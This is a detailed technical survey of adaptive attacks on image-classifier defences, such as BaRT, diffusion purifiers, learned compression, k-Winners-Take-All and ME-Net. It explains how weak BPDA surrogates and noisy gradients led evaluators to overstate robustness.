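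Suppose a crop removes 50 columns from the left of a 224-pixel-wide image and 10 from the right, then stretches the remaining 164 columns to 224. The leftmost output column now shows what was in input column 50, but the surrogate's version of it depends on nothing beyond input column 11. In a photograph of a beach, those columns may have similar colours, so the surrogate's output can still look roughly right. But an attacker who follows the surrogate's gradient for that output column will change pixels that the real crop removes. The gradient also misses the true source of other output columns, about two thirds of them in total, because that source is more than 11 columns away.

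All the surrogates had a mean squared error below 0.01 per pixel. An error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical difference of 0.1 in each colour value, which is more than the attack's budget of 0.063.

Sitawarin and colleagues suggest three further causes. Training may have stopped at a poor solution. The surrogates were trained on untransformed images, but in an attack most of them receive images that earlier transformations have already distorted. And one inaccurate derivative in the chain can make the whole product inaccurate. As a rough illustration, if each of ten surrogates reversed 5% of the gradient's signs at random, only about 67% of the signs would be correct after all ten. The experiments don't show how much each cause contributed.

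The identity is also inaccurate for cropping, but it is exact for noise that doesn't depend on the image and close for mild blurring, and a product of ten identities can't magnify an error. This may be why it did better than the trained networks.

EOT can't correct a bad surrogate, because an error that appears in every draw remains in the average. More steps may not help either. When BaRT's designers raised the number of PGD steps from 40 to 520 against five transformations, top-1 accuracy fell only from 19.4% to 18.3%. They thought this was because it is hard to find one change that works against many chains, but an attack using a wrong gradient would also level off.

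A defence can thus survive BPDA because the attacker's surrogate is poor, and the defence's designers have little incentive to find a better one. Sitawarin and colleagues advise designers of random defences to use only differentiable transformations, because these allow a reliable evaluation and make adversarial training easier. In their tests, the strongest attack left 26.06% accuracy without the non-differentiable transformations and 25.24% with them, so removing them made little difference. Full BaRT's true accuracy under attack could be lower than 25.24%, because that attack relied on trained surrogates for the non-differentiable steps.

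### How randomness hides the gradient

Exact gradients solve only part of the attacker's problem. Sitawarin and colleagues next built the strongest random defence they could from differentiable transformations. They used an automated search to select 18 types of transformation and tune their settings, and the defence applied up to 14 per chain. Even with exact gradients, ordinary PGD with EOT reduced its accuracy on Imagenette only from 89.04% to 70.79%.

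The gradients varied too much from draw to draw. Sitawarin and colleagues measured the variance of their signs as 0.97, on a scale where 0 means every draw gives the same sign and 1 means plus and minus are equally common. A single draw therefore agrees with the majority sign for at most about 59% of the colour values, compared with 50% by chance. If the agreement were 59% everywhere, a majority vote over ten draws would get roughly 70% of the signs right, and one over 100 draws about 96%.

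For smooth, convex problems, theory gives the error of such a search after T steps as being on the order of

1/T + σ/√T

where σ² is the variance of the gradient estimates. When σ is large, the second term dominates, and halving it takes four times as many steps. A classifier's loss isn't convex, so this is only a guide, but it suggests that an attacker should look for ways to reduce the variance.

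BaRT's designers had also seen signs of this noise. They measured the cosine similarity between successive gradients, ignoring its sign, so 1 means the same or opposite direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The similarity fell from 0.28 without transformations to 0.016 with ten. They concluded that no single change to the image could work against so many chains. But successive gradients would also look unrelated if they shared a useful direction and each estimate was mostly noise.

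### A stronger attack

Sitawarin and colleagues made four changes to the standard attack.

1. All ten draws in a step use the same transformations in the same order, and only their other random settings differ. This change alone lowered accuracy from 70.79% to 51.44%.
2. The attack averages the classifier's logits over the draws, then maximises the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. Standard EOT averages the cross-entropy losses of the separate draws.
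3. On the backward pass, it halves the gradient through the network's residual blocks, which gives more weight to the connections that bypass them.
4. Each step follows several running averages of past gradients, with different memory lengths. This technique, called aggregated momentum, averages out noise over time.

| Attack | Imagenette, ε = 16/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.04% | 81.12% |
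| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.46% | 61.13% |
| PGD with EOT | 70.79% | 33.83% |
| New attack | 6.34% | 29.91% |

On Imagenette, accuracy under attack was 23% when the attack used momentum but neither the new loss nor the change to the backward pass, and 51% when it used both of those without momentum. The full attack needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy levelled off. AutoAttack did badly because it usually stops once an image has fooled the classifier, and a randomized classifier may get the same image right the next time.

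Adding adversarial training to the random defence raised its accuracy to only 8.68% on Imagenette, but to 41.30% on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network without random transformations did better on both, keeping 37.10% and 45.30% respectively. Sitawarin and colleagues could use only 50 attack steps per training image, far too few for this attack to work well. As with thermometer encoding, training against a weak attack gave limited protection.

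The 6.34% applies to their tuned defence. For the rebuilt BaRT itself, the lowest accuracy they report is 25.24%.

Some random defences can be broken with a simpler attack. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) repeated earlier attacks on five random defences with one draw per step instead of 10 to 1,000. After adjusting the step size and the number of steps, they still succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images, because many steps average out moderate randomness without extra draws at each step. EOT helped against heavier noise. With 1,000 gradient computations in total, 100 steps of ten draws each forced the chosen label on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps of one draw.

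### Robustness and retraining

Gao and colleagues also found that random defences become weaker as the classifier adapts to them. They tested chains of up to six BaRT transformations on Imagenette at ε = 8/255. Before retraining, the chains lowered clean accuracy but made attacks harder. Retraining on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90% and the attack's success rate to nearly 100%.

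They explain this with a model in which each image is a single number x, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean +1 or −1, depending on its class. The undefended classifier predicts the class from the sign of x. The defence adds a random number with mean 1, which retraining can compensate for by moving the classifier's threshold from 0 to 1. The table uses their formulas with an attack budget of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 for the added number.

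| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Defended, not retrained | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Defended and retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Retrained, with a vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the middle column, which ignores images that the classifier got wrong before the attack. On that measure, the defence helps until retraining and voting remove its effect. In the last column, which counts all images, the defence never helps.

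*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) reports that BaRT's designers trained its classifier on images with at most five transformations but tested it with up to ten. The classifier may therefore not have adapted fully to long chains, which could be one reason why ten transformations seemed so much more robust than five.

### Black-box attacks

A transfer attack does not use trained surrogates. Mahmood and colleagues rebuilt BaRT for CIFAR-10 and tested it against an attacker who had the training data but no access to the defence. The table shows BaRT's accuracy under an iterated gradient attack with momentum.

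| Transformations | Clean accuracy | Under transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | 38.4% |
| 1 | 85.7% | 47.3% |
| 4 | 75.1% | 44.5% |
| 7 | 61.1% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 48.7% | 36.5% |

Applying a single transformation gave the best protection. With ten transformations, the classifier misclassified more than half of the clean images and did slightly worse under attack than an undefended network.

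A stronger attacker could also query the defence and train a substitute network on its outputs. When this attacker had all the training data, every version of BaRT was at least 12 percentage points more accurate than the undefended network. With less data, the version with ten transformations usually did worse than no defence. On Fashion-MNIST, six transformations raised accuracy under the stronger attack by more than 25 points but lowered clean accuracy by about 15 points, and eight brought no further gain. Mahmood and colleagues concluded that designers have to choose the transformations separately for each dataset.

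## Diffusion purifiers and learned image compression

BaRT chains up to ten different random transformations. A diffusion purifier also applies a long chain of random steps, but each step runs the same differentiable neural network, so in principle an attacker doesn't need BPDA. Many evaluators used it anyway to save memory, and their results made diffusion purifiers look much stronger than they are.

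### Adding noise and removing it again

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images a little at a time, and can generate new pictures by starting from pure noise. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one as a defence called DiffPure. It first mixes the incoming image x with Gaussian noise n:

xₜ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · n

The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, adding a little fresh noise at each, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

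On CIFAR-10, DiffPure adds as much noise as the first 100 of the model's 1,000 steps. With the usual noise schedule, α is then about 0.90, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 on diffusion models' usual scale of −1 to 1. That is about five times the attacker's budget of 8/255, which is 0.063 on the same scale.

Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distribution of adversarial images steadily closer to that of clean images. Too much noise erases the picture's content, so the amount has to be a compromise. The proof doesn't guarantee that any particular image will get the right label, and an attacker can search for images on which the purifier fails.

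In the first results, DiffPure classified 89.02% of clean images correctly and 70.64% under AutoAttack at 8/255, with gradients averaged over 20 random draws. Its accuracy under attack was more than five points above that of the best network of the same size adversarially trained without extra data.

### Why evaluators used the identity

Backpropagation needs the intermediate values of every step, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. DiffPure runs a large network 100 times per image, but in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim found that a 40-gigabyte graphics card could hold at most 20 denoising steps.

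BPDA with the identity surrogate avoids the problem, because the attacker can run the purifier forwards without storing anything. According to Lee and Kim, most designers of diffusion purifiers considered this the strongest white-box attack available.

Nie and colleagues also tried the adjoint method, which describes the denoising as a differential equation and obtains the gradient by solving a second equation in the opposite direction. Its memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. In their tests, DiffPure's accuracy was 81.40% under BPDA, but 70.64% under AutoAttack with adjoint gradients. BPDA therefore overstated DiffPure's robustness by at least ten points.

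### What better gradients found

Adjoint gradients are only as accurate as the software that solves the equation. Lee and Kim instead backpropagated through the purifier itself when they had enough memory. Otherwise they used a copy that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps (20 instead of 100 for DiffPure).

The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Both attacks averaged the gradient over 20 random draws. BPDA ran for 100 steps and PGD for 200.

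| Defence | Identity BPDA | Gradient through the purifier or a shortened copy |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| Gradual noise schedule | 88.40% | 55.82% |

GDMP purifies the image four times and steers the result towards the incoming image. ADP needs at most eight steps, so its gradients are exact. The last defence, Lee and Kim's own, purifies eight times with increasing amounts of noise. Its clean accuracy is 90.16%, so BPDA fooled it on hardly any images. The extra PGD steps are unlikely to explain gaps of 33 to 52 points.

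The quality of the copy mattered. DiffPure's accuracy was 46.84% when the copy had 20 steps, 50.12% with ten and 62.93% with four.

BPDA also failed to reveal large differences between designs. Lee and Kim tested GDMP without steering and with steering based on two measures of distance to the incoming image. Under BPDA, all three versions had accuracies between 74% and 76%. With better gradients, accuracy was 38.44% without steering, 24.06% with squared distance and 6.88% with a measure of structural similarity. Steering weakened the defence, presumably because it pulls the result back towards the adversarial image.

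In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) computed the exact gradient of DiffPure with gradient checkpointing, which stores only some of the intermediate values and recomputes the rest as needed. With 200 steps and 20 draws, accuracy fell to 45.83%. Doubling the draws gave 45.64% and doubling the steps 46.16%, so the attack had levelled off. They compare their result with Lee and Kim's 51.13%, but that figure is for a larger classifier. Lee and Kim had already reported 46.84% for the smaller one, so using exact gradients may have been only slightly more effective than using the shortened copy.

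*DiffAttack* (2023) saves memory by backpropagating through one segment of the diffusion process at a time. It also adds a loss that pushes the intermediate images off course, because the gradient of the final label can vanish or explode over so many steps. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the attack in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. It was about as strong as PGD against DiffPure, leaving 47.16% accuracy compared with 47.98%, but weaker than PGD against GDMP, leaving 54.27% compared with 36.72%.

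*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two later attacks that also take gradients through a diffusion process. DiffHammer (2024) replaces the plain average over random draws with a loss modelled on the expectation–maximisation algorithm. DiffBreak (2025) limits a measure of perceived difference instead of the ℓ∞ distance, so its results aren't directly comparable with those at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

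### Why the identity fits so badly

Wang and colleagues list identity BPDA as ineffective against diffusion purifiers. A simplified calculation shows one reason. Suppose that the strength of some pattern, such as a broad shading or a fine checkerboard, varies between natural images according to a normal distribution with variance v. If the diffusion model is perfect, the strength of the pattern after purification depends on its strength in the incoming image with a slope of

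v / (v + s²), where s² = (1 − α)/α ≈ 0.12

The purifier has a slope of 0.99 along a broad pattern with a variance of 10, so it keeps almost all of any change to that pattern. Its slope is about 0.08 along a faint pattern with a variance of 0.01, so it removes about 92% of any change. Approximating the purifier with the identity sets both slopes to 1, so the attacker wastes much of the budget on changes that the purifier mostly removes.

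Total variance minimisation also removes fine detail, and BPDA still broke it. Diffusion purifiers may differ because the diffusion model generates new detail to replace what the noise destroyed. The classifier's gradient then depends partly on generated details that will be different in the next draw. Averaging over draws reduces this variation but doesn't correct the slopes.

### What the remaining accuracy means

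DiffPure kept 81% accuracy under BPDA but only 46% under exact gradients, so BPDA's weak gradient accounts for about 35 percentage points. The remaining 46% is harder to interpret because the purifier is random and no proof supports the figure.

Some of this robustness depends on the attacker not knowing the random draws. *PurSAMERE* cites tests by Liu and colleagues in which the attacker knew them. A purifier of the DiffPure type then kept only 16.8% accuracy at 8/255, and a version without fresh noise during denoising kept 4.98%. White-box evaluations normally keep the random numbers secret, so these results don't contradict the 46%. But they suggest that purification removes few adversarial changes for good. For most images, the attacker can find a change that survives any single known draw, but has difficulty finding one that survives all draws.

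Early attacks also made randomness look more protective than it was. When Nie and colleagues removed the fresh noise from the denoising steps, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, a drop of about 31 points. In a similar comparison with exact gradients, Li and colleagues measured 45.83% with fresh noise and 41.21% without, a difference of less than five points.

A purifier that reliably removes adversarial changes should also help a classifier that is already robust. Nie and colleagues reported this benefit using adjoint gradients, but Lee and Kim found that a purifier reduced accuracy. One adversarially trained network had 69.03% accuracy on its own, 58.24% behind a purifier with 100 noise steps and 52.97% with 200.

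Wang and colleagues also tested transfer attacks. They made adversarial images against one diffusion purifier and tried them unchanged on other purifiers in front of the same classifier, including other diffusion models, simple filters and JPEG. At 4/255, the attack succeeded on an average of 80.4% of the images that every system had originally classified correctly. This high rate suggests that the purifiers' individual designs add little robustness.

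### The identity surrogate in recent papers

The weakness of identity BPDA has been public since 2023, but new defences still report results with it. Sun and colleagues propose adding less noise to images that already look clean and more to those that look altered. In tests using 20 draws at 8/255, adding their method to DiffPure changed accuracy from 81.90% to 82.10% under BPDA, and from 47.98% to 48.63% with gradients from a shortened copy. Because the paper reports both results, readers can disregard the BPDA figures. The gains in both tests are about as small as the variation between runs, but clean accuracy rose from 89.71% to 93.29%.

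*PurSAMERE* reports only BPDA results. Its purifier searches near the incoming image for one that a denoiser would restore well after random noise was added, going through 232 noise levels in turn. With a fixed random seed known to the attacker, accuracy at 8/255 was 69.08% after 20 steps of BPDA and 67.9% after 200 steps (tested on 1,000 images), compared with 85.68% on clean images. As with BaRT, the longer attack's failure to do much better is only weak evidence of robustness.

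*PurSAMERE* justifies using the identity by arguing that clipping and the optimisation loop make the purifier hard to differentiate. However, clipping has a derivative almost everywhere, and an attacker could try backpropagating through a shortened loop, as Lee and Kim did for GDMP. The paper reports no such attack.

The comparison with other defences in *PurSAMERE* also looks uneven. It lists DiffPure at 42.2% under "BPDA200+EoT20", citing *ADBM*. But *ADBM* describes its attack as using the full gradient, and 42.2% almost exactly matches its full-gradient result for a five-step version of DiffPure. Under identity BPDA, DiffPure kept 81.40%, more than the 67.9% reported for *PurSAMERE*, although the attacker in the DiffPure test didn't know the random draws. These results therefore don't show which of the two defences is more robust.

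*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on pictures of web pages shown to AI agents. Its attack computes exact gradients through every denoising step, including those of Sun and colleagues' method, and uses BPDA only where it has to, for JPEG. Running the attack for longer on 20 pages lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 15 points, so exact gradients alone had not been enough.

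### Learned compression and realism

JPEG represents an image with fixed wave patterns. A learned codec instead uses two neural networks, an encoder that turns the image into a compact code and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that code. As a defence, it compresses and decompresses each image before classification, as JPEG does.

Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, asked whether such codecs resist adaptive attacks. They argue that the important property is realism. Training a codec typically means minimising

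loss = rate + λ · D − β · R

The rate is the size of the compressed file, and D, the distortion, is the average difference between an image and its reconstruction. R, the realism, is minus the distance between the distribution of reconstructed images and that of natural images. Measuring it doesn't require comparing a reconstruction with its original. The constants λ and β set the weight of each term.

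For example, a codec might discard the exact texture of the leaves on a tree. The reconstruction with the lowest expected distortion is then a green blur, the average of all the textures that could have been there. A realistic decoder generates sharp leaves, which look natural but differ from the real ones.

Räber and colleagues give two reasons why a realistic decoder should make attacks harder. First, it avoids the blur and artefacts that make a reconstruction look unnatural, and classifiers often do badly on images unlike those they were trained on. Second, the detail it generates can hide the attacker's changes, much as the detail generated by a diffusion model does.

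### Four attacks on learned codecs

The experiments used ImageNet and several codecs. CRDR has a setting for realism, so the same network can produce low-realism or high-realism images. HiFiC is a high-realism counterpart of an older codec called Hyperprior. ELIC and JPEG are not designed for realism. Besides an attack on the classifier alone, Räber and colleagues tried four that take the codec into account:

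- PGD with gradients through the codec itself, using Shin and Song's smoother rounding for JPEG.
- BPDA with the identity surrogate.
- BPDA with a trained surrogate, a U-Net. This type of network shrinks the image, processes it and enlarges it again. It learned to reproduce the codec's output on clean and noisy images.
- An attack on the compressor, which ignores the classifier and maximises the squared difference between x and g(x), hoping that a badly distorted picture will get the wrong label.

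The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier at 8/255.

| Codec | No attack | Codec's gradient | Identity | U-Net | Attack on compressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 78.72% | 3.18% | 0.02% | 78.67% |
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 6.65% | 32.19% | 7.98% | 55.37% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 8.60% | 33.58% | 12.12% | 36.96% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 23.92% | 50.77% | 26.64% | 49.35% |
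| ELIC | 60.03% | 9.01% | 27.24% | 4.98% | 51.63% |
| JPEG | 70.30% | 5.19% | 10.01% | 0.24% | 64.75% |

Hyperprior is a clear case for BPDA. Its own gradient was useless to an attacker, and replacing it with random numbers made almost no difference even over 400 steps, but the identity surrogate reduced accuracy to 3.18%. With HiFiC and both versions of CRDR, as with diffusion purifiers, the identity surrogate gave a weak attack and the defence's own gradient gave a much stronger one. An evaluator who tried only one of the two methods would have badly overestimated the robustness of some of these codecs.

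The attack on the compressor did little damage, since a distorted picture can still show a recognisable object.

The U-Net worked better than the identity on every codec, whereas the surrogates trained for BaRT had done worse than the identity. But the comparison between the U-Net and the identity isn't fair, because the U-Net attack ran for 100 steps, while the identity attack and PGD ran for only ten.

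### Ten steps are too few

Räber and colleagues repeated the attack through CRDR's own gradient, using more steps and 5,000 images. Clean accuracy on these images was 46.14% with low realism and 62.02% with high realism.

| Steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% | 8.56% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% | 3.12% | 10.86% |
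| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% | 2.42% | 8.86% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% | 1.52% | 6.46% |

At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the high-realism codec's accuracy was nearly three quarters lower under a 400-step attack than under a ten-step one. Under 100-step attacks, accuracy was 8.86% when the attack used the codec's own gradient and 26.64% when it used the U-Net's, so the U-Net was a poor surrogate for this codec.

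The longer runs also undermine one of the paper's explanations. At 16/255, the U-Net left high-realism CRDR with 7.98%, compared with 13.93% for the codec's own gradient. Räber and colleagues suggest this is because true gradients become less effective at large budgets. With 100 steps, however, the codec's gradient left only 2.54%, so the U-Net's apparent advantage came from its longer run.

### Does realism make a codec robust?

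The high-realism version of CRDR kept more accuracy in every run. Part of the difference comes from its higher clean accuracy. But at 4/255 and 400 steps, it kept 31% of its clean accuracy, compared with 17% for the low-realism version. Räber and colleagues found that accuracy under attack rose steadily with the realism setting, while the best setting for distortion was somewhere in the middle.

They argue that this is genuine robustness rather than a weak gradient. When they raised the budget to 16/255, 400 steps of PGD reduced the high-realism version to 1.30%, so its gradient clearly carries information. They also measured how rough the loss is around attacked images, because a rough loss makes gradients unreliable. The loss had a standard deviation of 0.33 with low realism and 0.32 with high realism, so realism doesn't seem to add roughness.

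Neither argument is conclusive. An attack that uses a poor gradient can succeed with a large budget and still miss adversarial examples within a small budget. Both versions are also about six times as rough as the classifier alone, at 0.05, so the gradient may be unreliable for both.

Another of their experiments gives more direct evidence of a weak gradient. They attacked the high-realism codec with gradients computed at lower realism settings. At 8/255 and ten steps, accuracy was 24.32% with the codec's own gradient and 21.18% with the gradient from a much lower setting. For the low-realism codec, its own gradient worked best. Realism therefore does seem to obscure the gradient, but the effect was only about three percentage points of accuracy in this test.

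Repeated compression obscures the gradient far more. After 50 rounds of JPEG, a classifier appeared to keep 67.92% accuracy at 8/255 when the attacker differentiated through all 50 rounds. When the attacker used a single round instead, accuracy fell to 7.10%. A shortened copy of the defence can therefore produce a stronger attack than the full gradient does, although for DiffPure shorter copies made the attack weaker.

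The low-realism codecs retain little robustness. For high-realism CRDR, 19.22% at 4/255 is an upper bound, and some of that robustness may be real. This result weakens the paper's claim that CRDR is about as robust as diffusion purifiers. The paper bases that claim on 35.88% for CRDR after ten steps, compared with 38.71% and 42.15% for two diffusion defences that were attacked with 20 steps and 20 random draws per step.

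Räber and colleagues also attacked Lee and Kim's diffusion defence, first with a U-Net surrogate. At 8/255 the attack failed, leaving accuracy on 100 images at 69%, compared with 68% before the attack. At 64/255 it reduced accuracy to 12%, compared with 27% for random noise. They conclude that the surrogate's gradient carried no usable signal, but the 15-point gap suggests that it carried some. They then took exact gradients through a weaker version of the defence with nine denoising steps, for 100 iterations at 8/255. This left accuracy at about 20%, estimated from 64 images, and took two days on two graphics cards. High-realism CRDR had a lower accuracy of 8.86% after the same number of iterations, but it processes 100 images in about 1.5 seconds, while the full diffusion defence takes more than an hour.

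Like the diffusion purifiers in Lee and Kim's tests, CRDR made robust classifiers worse. Räber and colleagues placed the high-realism version in front of 11 leading adversarially trained ImageNet networks from RobustBench, and accuracy dropped for every one. One network's accuracy at 8/255, for example, fell from 49.42% to 41.66%. They suggest that compression discards features these networks rely on, or that the networks have adapted too closely to the kind of noise PGD produces, but they did not test either explanation.

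## Telling a robust defence from a poor surrogate

Much of DiffPure's 81% accuracy under identity BPDA came from a poor surrogate, but one could not tell this from the accuracy alone. Other comparisons can help distinguish a weak attack from a robust defence.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest an attack is failing for lack of a useful gradient.

1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack can improve on its first step, so it should win unless it gets stuck.
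2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows and more. The transferred examples that beat the direct attack on thermometer encoding were a sign of this kind.
3. Attacks without a limit on the change don't always succeed. Such an attacker could simply replace the picture with one from another class. Even a budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 is enough to turn every image into the same grey square, so accuracy on ten equally common classes should be at most about 10%.
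4. Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks don't. Random changes rarely line up with the few harmful directions, so 100,000 random tries within the budget should not beat a working gradient attack.
5. A larger budget doesn't help. It permits every image that the smaller budget permits and many more, so the attack should succeed clearly more often.

A warning sign shows that something is wrong, but not always what. In *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) propose REAL, a purifier that changes the image first to make the classifier less certain, then to make it more certain. In one CIFAR-10 test, accuracy was lower under a one-step attack (58.29%) than under 20 steps of PGD with the same budget (62.43%). Both attacks appear to have targeted the classifier without the purifier. The longer attack probably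 fitted its changes more closely to that classifier, so the purifier undid more of them. Ma and colleagues tested BPDA separately, and this comparison has no bearing on those results.

Random search can also succeed because a defence's output is unstable. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues attacked a randomised defence built from generative models. A few thousand random changes per image reduced its accuracy on handwritten digits to below 50%. This worked because the defence was wrong in 5% to 10% of runs even on unaltered images, so an attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until the defence made a mistake.

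### Why passing the checklist is not enough

Athalye and colleagues warned that the five signs might not cover every case, but many researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as evidence of sound gradients. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020), for example, uses several of them as "sanity checks" on its gradients.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, give a counterexample called parametric noise injection. This defence adds random noise to a network's weights each time it runs:

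w̃ = w + α · η

The defence draws η from a normal distribution with the same spread as the layer's weights, and the network learns the scale α during adversarial training. The defence's designers reported that it showed none of the five signs.

Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked them at ε = 4/255. The attacks with EOT averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise at each step.

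| Network | Clean | One step | One step, EOT | Ten steps | Ten steps, EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 78.12% | 61.72% | – | 50.94% | – |
| Noise, one scale per layer | 82.02% | 71.24% | 60.64% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| Noise, one scale per weight | 79.76% | 72.42% | 62.86% | 63.40% | 48.00% |

The noise seemed to add about ten points of robust accuracy when the attack did not use EOT, but the noisy networks were less robust than the ordinary one when it did.

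Ten attack steps did much more damage than one, so the usual comparison between them does not reveal a problem here. But one step with EOT did about as much damage as ten steps without it, which suggests that noisy gradients weakened the longer attack. The same noise may have weakened the attack used for training, which would explain why the noisy networks had higher clean accuracy and lower true robustness.

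Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the checklist, but note that this may still miss some cases. They relied on the designers' report for the claim that the defence passes all five checks.

### k-Winners-Take-All

Some defences have a derivative almost everywhere, but it is useless to an attacker. k-Winners-Take-All keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the outputs (0.90, 0.50, 0.49, 0.10) become (0.90, 0.50, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the third output to 0.51, the result is (0.90, 0, 0.51, 0). The exact derivative describes the network only for changes too small to cause such a switch, and k-Winners-Take-All is meant to stop gradient attacks in this way.

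They reported 13.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a normally trained network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. Their gradient attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts. They also used transfer attacks, but no attacks that queried the defended network for scores or labels.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. When they plotted the network's output along a random direction, it was roughly constant over short stretches and then jumped, even though the largest change to the image was 0.1%.

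They therefore estimated how the loss changes over a wider area, using 20,000 random perturbations per step with a standard deviation of 8/255. A standard way to do this is

gradient ≈ (1/(M·σ²)) · Σⱼ δⱼ · [ L(x + δⱼ) − L(x − δⱼ) ]

where the sum runs over M/2 random perturbations δⱼ, M is 20,000 and σ is 8/255. Each term compares the loss on opposite sides of the image, so it includes any jumps in between.

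The formula printed in the paper instead averages exact gradients at the random points. This is probably a misprint, because it would leave out the jumps and doesn't fit the description of the attack as a black-box method based on finite differences.

After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the normally trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The same type of network reaches more than 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding the defence removed almost all the benefit of that training. The attack needed about two million evaluations per image. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether BPDA with a smooth version of k-Winners-Take-All, which would take far less computation, would also work.

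### ME-Net

ME-Net, which drops random pixels and fills them in by matrix estimation, had a more careful evaluation. It used BPDA with the identity, restarted the attack from several random points, and included two further attacks designed for ME-Net. But each gradient came from a single random choice of pixels, which made it noisy, and restarting the attack doesn't reduce that noise. The two further attacks did less damage than ordinary BPDA, so they added little evidence of robustness.

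Tramèr and colleagues repeated the BPDA attack on CIFAR-10 with 200 steps at 8/255. Accuracy was 35% for a normally trained version of the defence and 50% for an adversarially trained one, in line with the original results. When they averaged the gradient over 40 random choices of pixels at each step, accuracy fell to 15% and 32%. As with thermometer encoding, the combined defence was weaker than adversarial training alone, probably because it was trained against the weaker attack.

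They then checked the surrogate and found that matrix estimation filled in very little, so its output was almost the same as the image with missing pixels. However, using the identity for only this step worked slightly less well than using it for the whole preprocessor. The original evaluation had needed EOT rather than a better surrogate.

The remaining 15% accuracy may partly reflect real robustness. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the preprocessor and attacked the classifier directly, they could not reduce its accuracy below 10%. Training on incomplete images seems to have made the network itself slightly more robust. A version with a different estimation method kept 13% accuracy under the same BPDA and EOT attack.

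### Reusing an old attack

ME-Net was one of 13 defences in the study, and Tramèr and colleagues found stronger attacks on all of them. Nearly all of these defences had come with an adaptive evaluation, compared with a third of defences in 2018 and almost none in 2017. But designers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that papers on attacks encouraged this by presenting only the final, successful attack and not how its inventors had found it. They conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, although the techniques needed for all 13 defences already existed.

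A detail of the attack can greatly change how robust a defence appears, as it did for Mixup Inference, which blends the incoming image with several others and averages the classifier's outputs. An attack that ignored the defence left 63.4% accuracy. The defence's designers made several adversarial examples separately and averaged the finished images, which left about 57%. Tramèr and colleagues saw this small difference as a warning, since knowing about a defence should normally help an attacker much more. They instead backpropagated through the blending at every step, and accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the undefended network's 42.5%.

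The study also describes BPDA as a kind of transfer attack from a nearly identical model. Ordinary transfer attacks are often weak because networks with the same architecture but different starting weights can process images very differently. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claimed accuracy below about 50%. BPDA keeps the target's weights and changes only the troublesome step, so the two models are much more alike. The comparison isn't exact, because BPDA also runs the real defence on the forward pass, but it explains why a bad surrogate weakens the attack so much. As the altered model's responses to image changes diverge from the real model's, BPDA becomes more like an ordinary transfer attack.

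### DRIFT: BPDA as the weaker attack

*DRIFT* places four small trained filters in front of an existing classifier and applies one, chosen at random, to each image. Training pushes the filters' gradients in different directions. This can be a real obstacle because an attacker has to settle on one image before the defence chooses its filter.

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 after 40 steps with five random draws per step.

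| Network | Clean | PGD with BPDA and EOT | PGD with EOT | AutoAttack with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2 | 84.66% | 60.19% | 53.78% | 50.12% |
| Inception-v3 | 80.96% | 53.68% | 50.40% | 49.66% |
| DeiT-S | 82.42% | 57.22% | 48.15% | 47.97% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.48% | 64.17% | 56.74% | 54.90% |

The designers emphasise the BPDA results, including the 60.19%. But the filters are differentiable, so BPDA replaces a usable derivative with the identity, which weakens the attack on all four networks. The other two attacks give better estimates of robustness.

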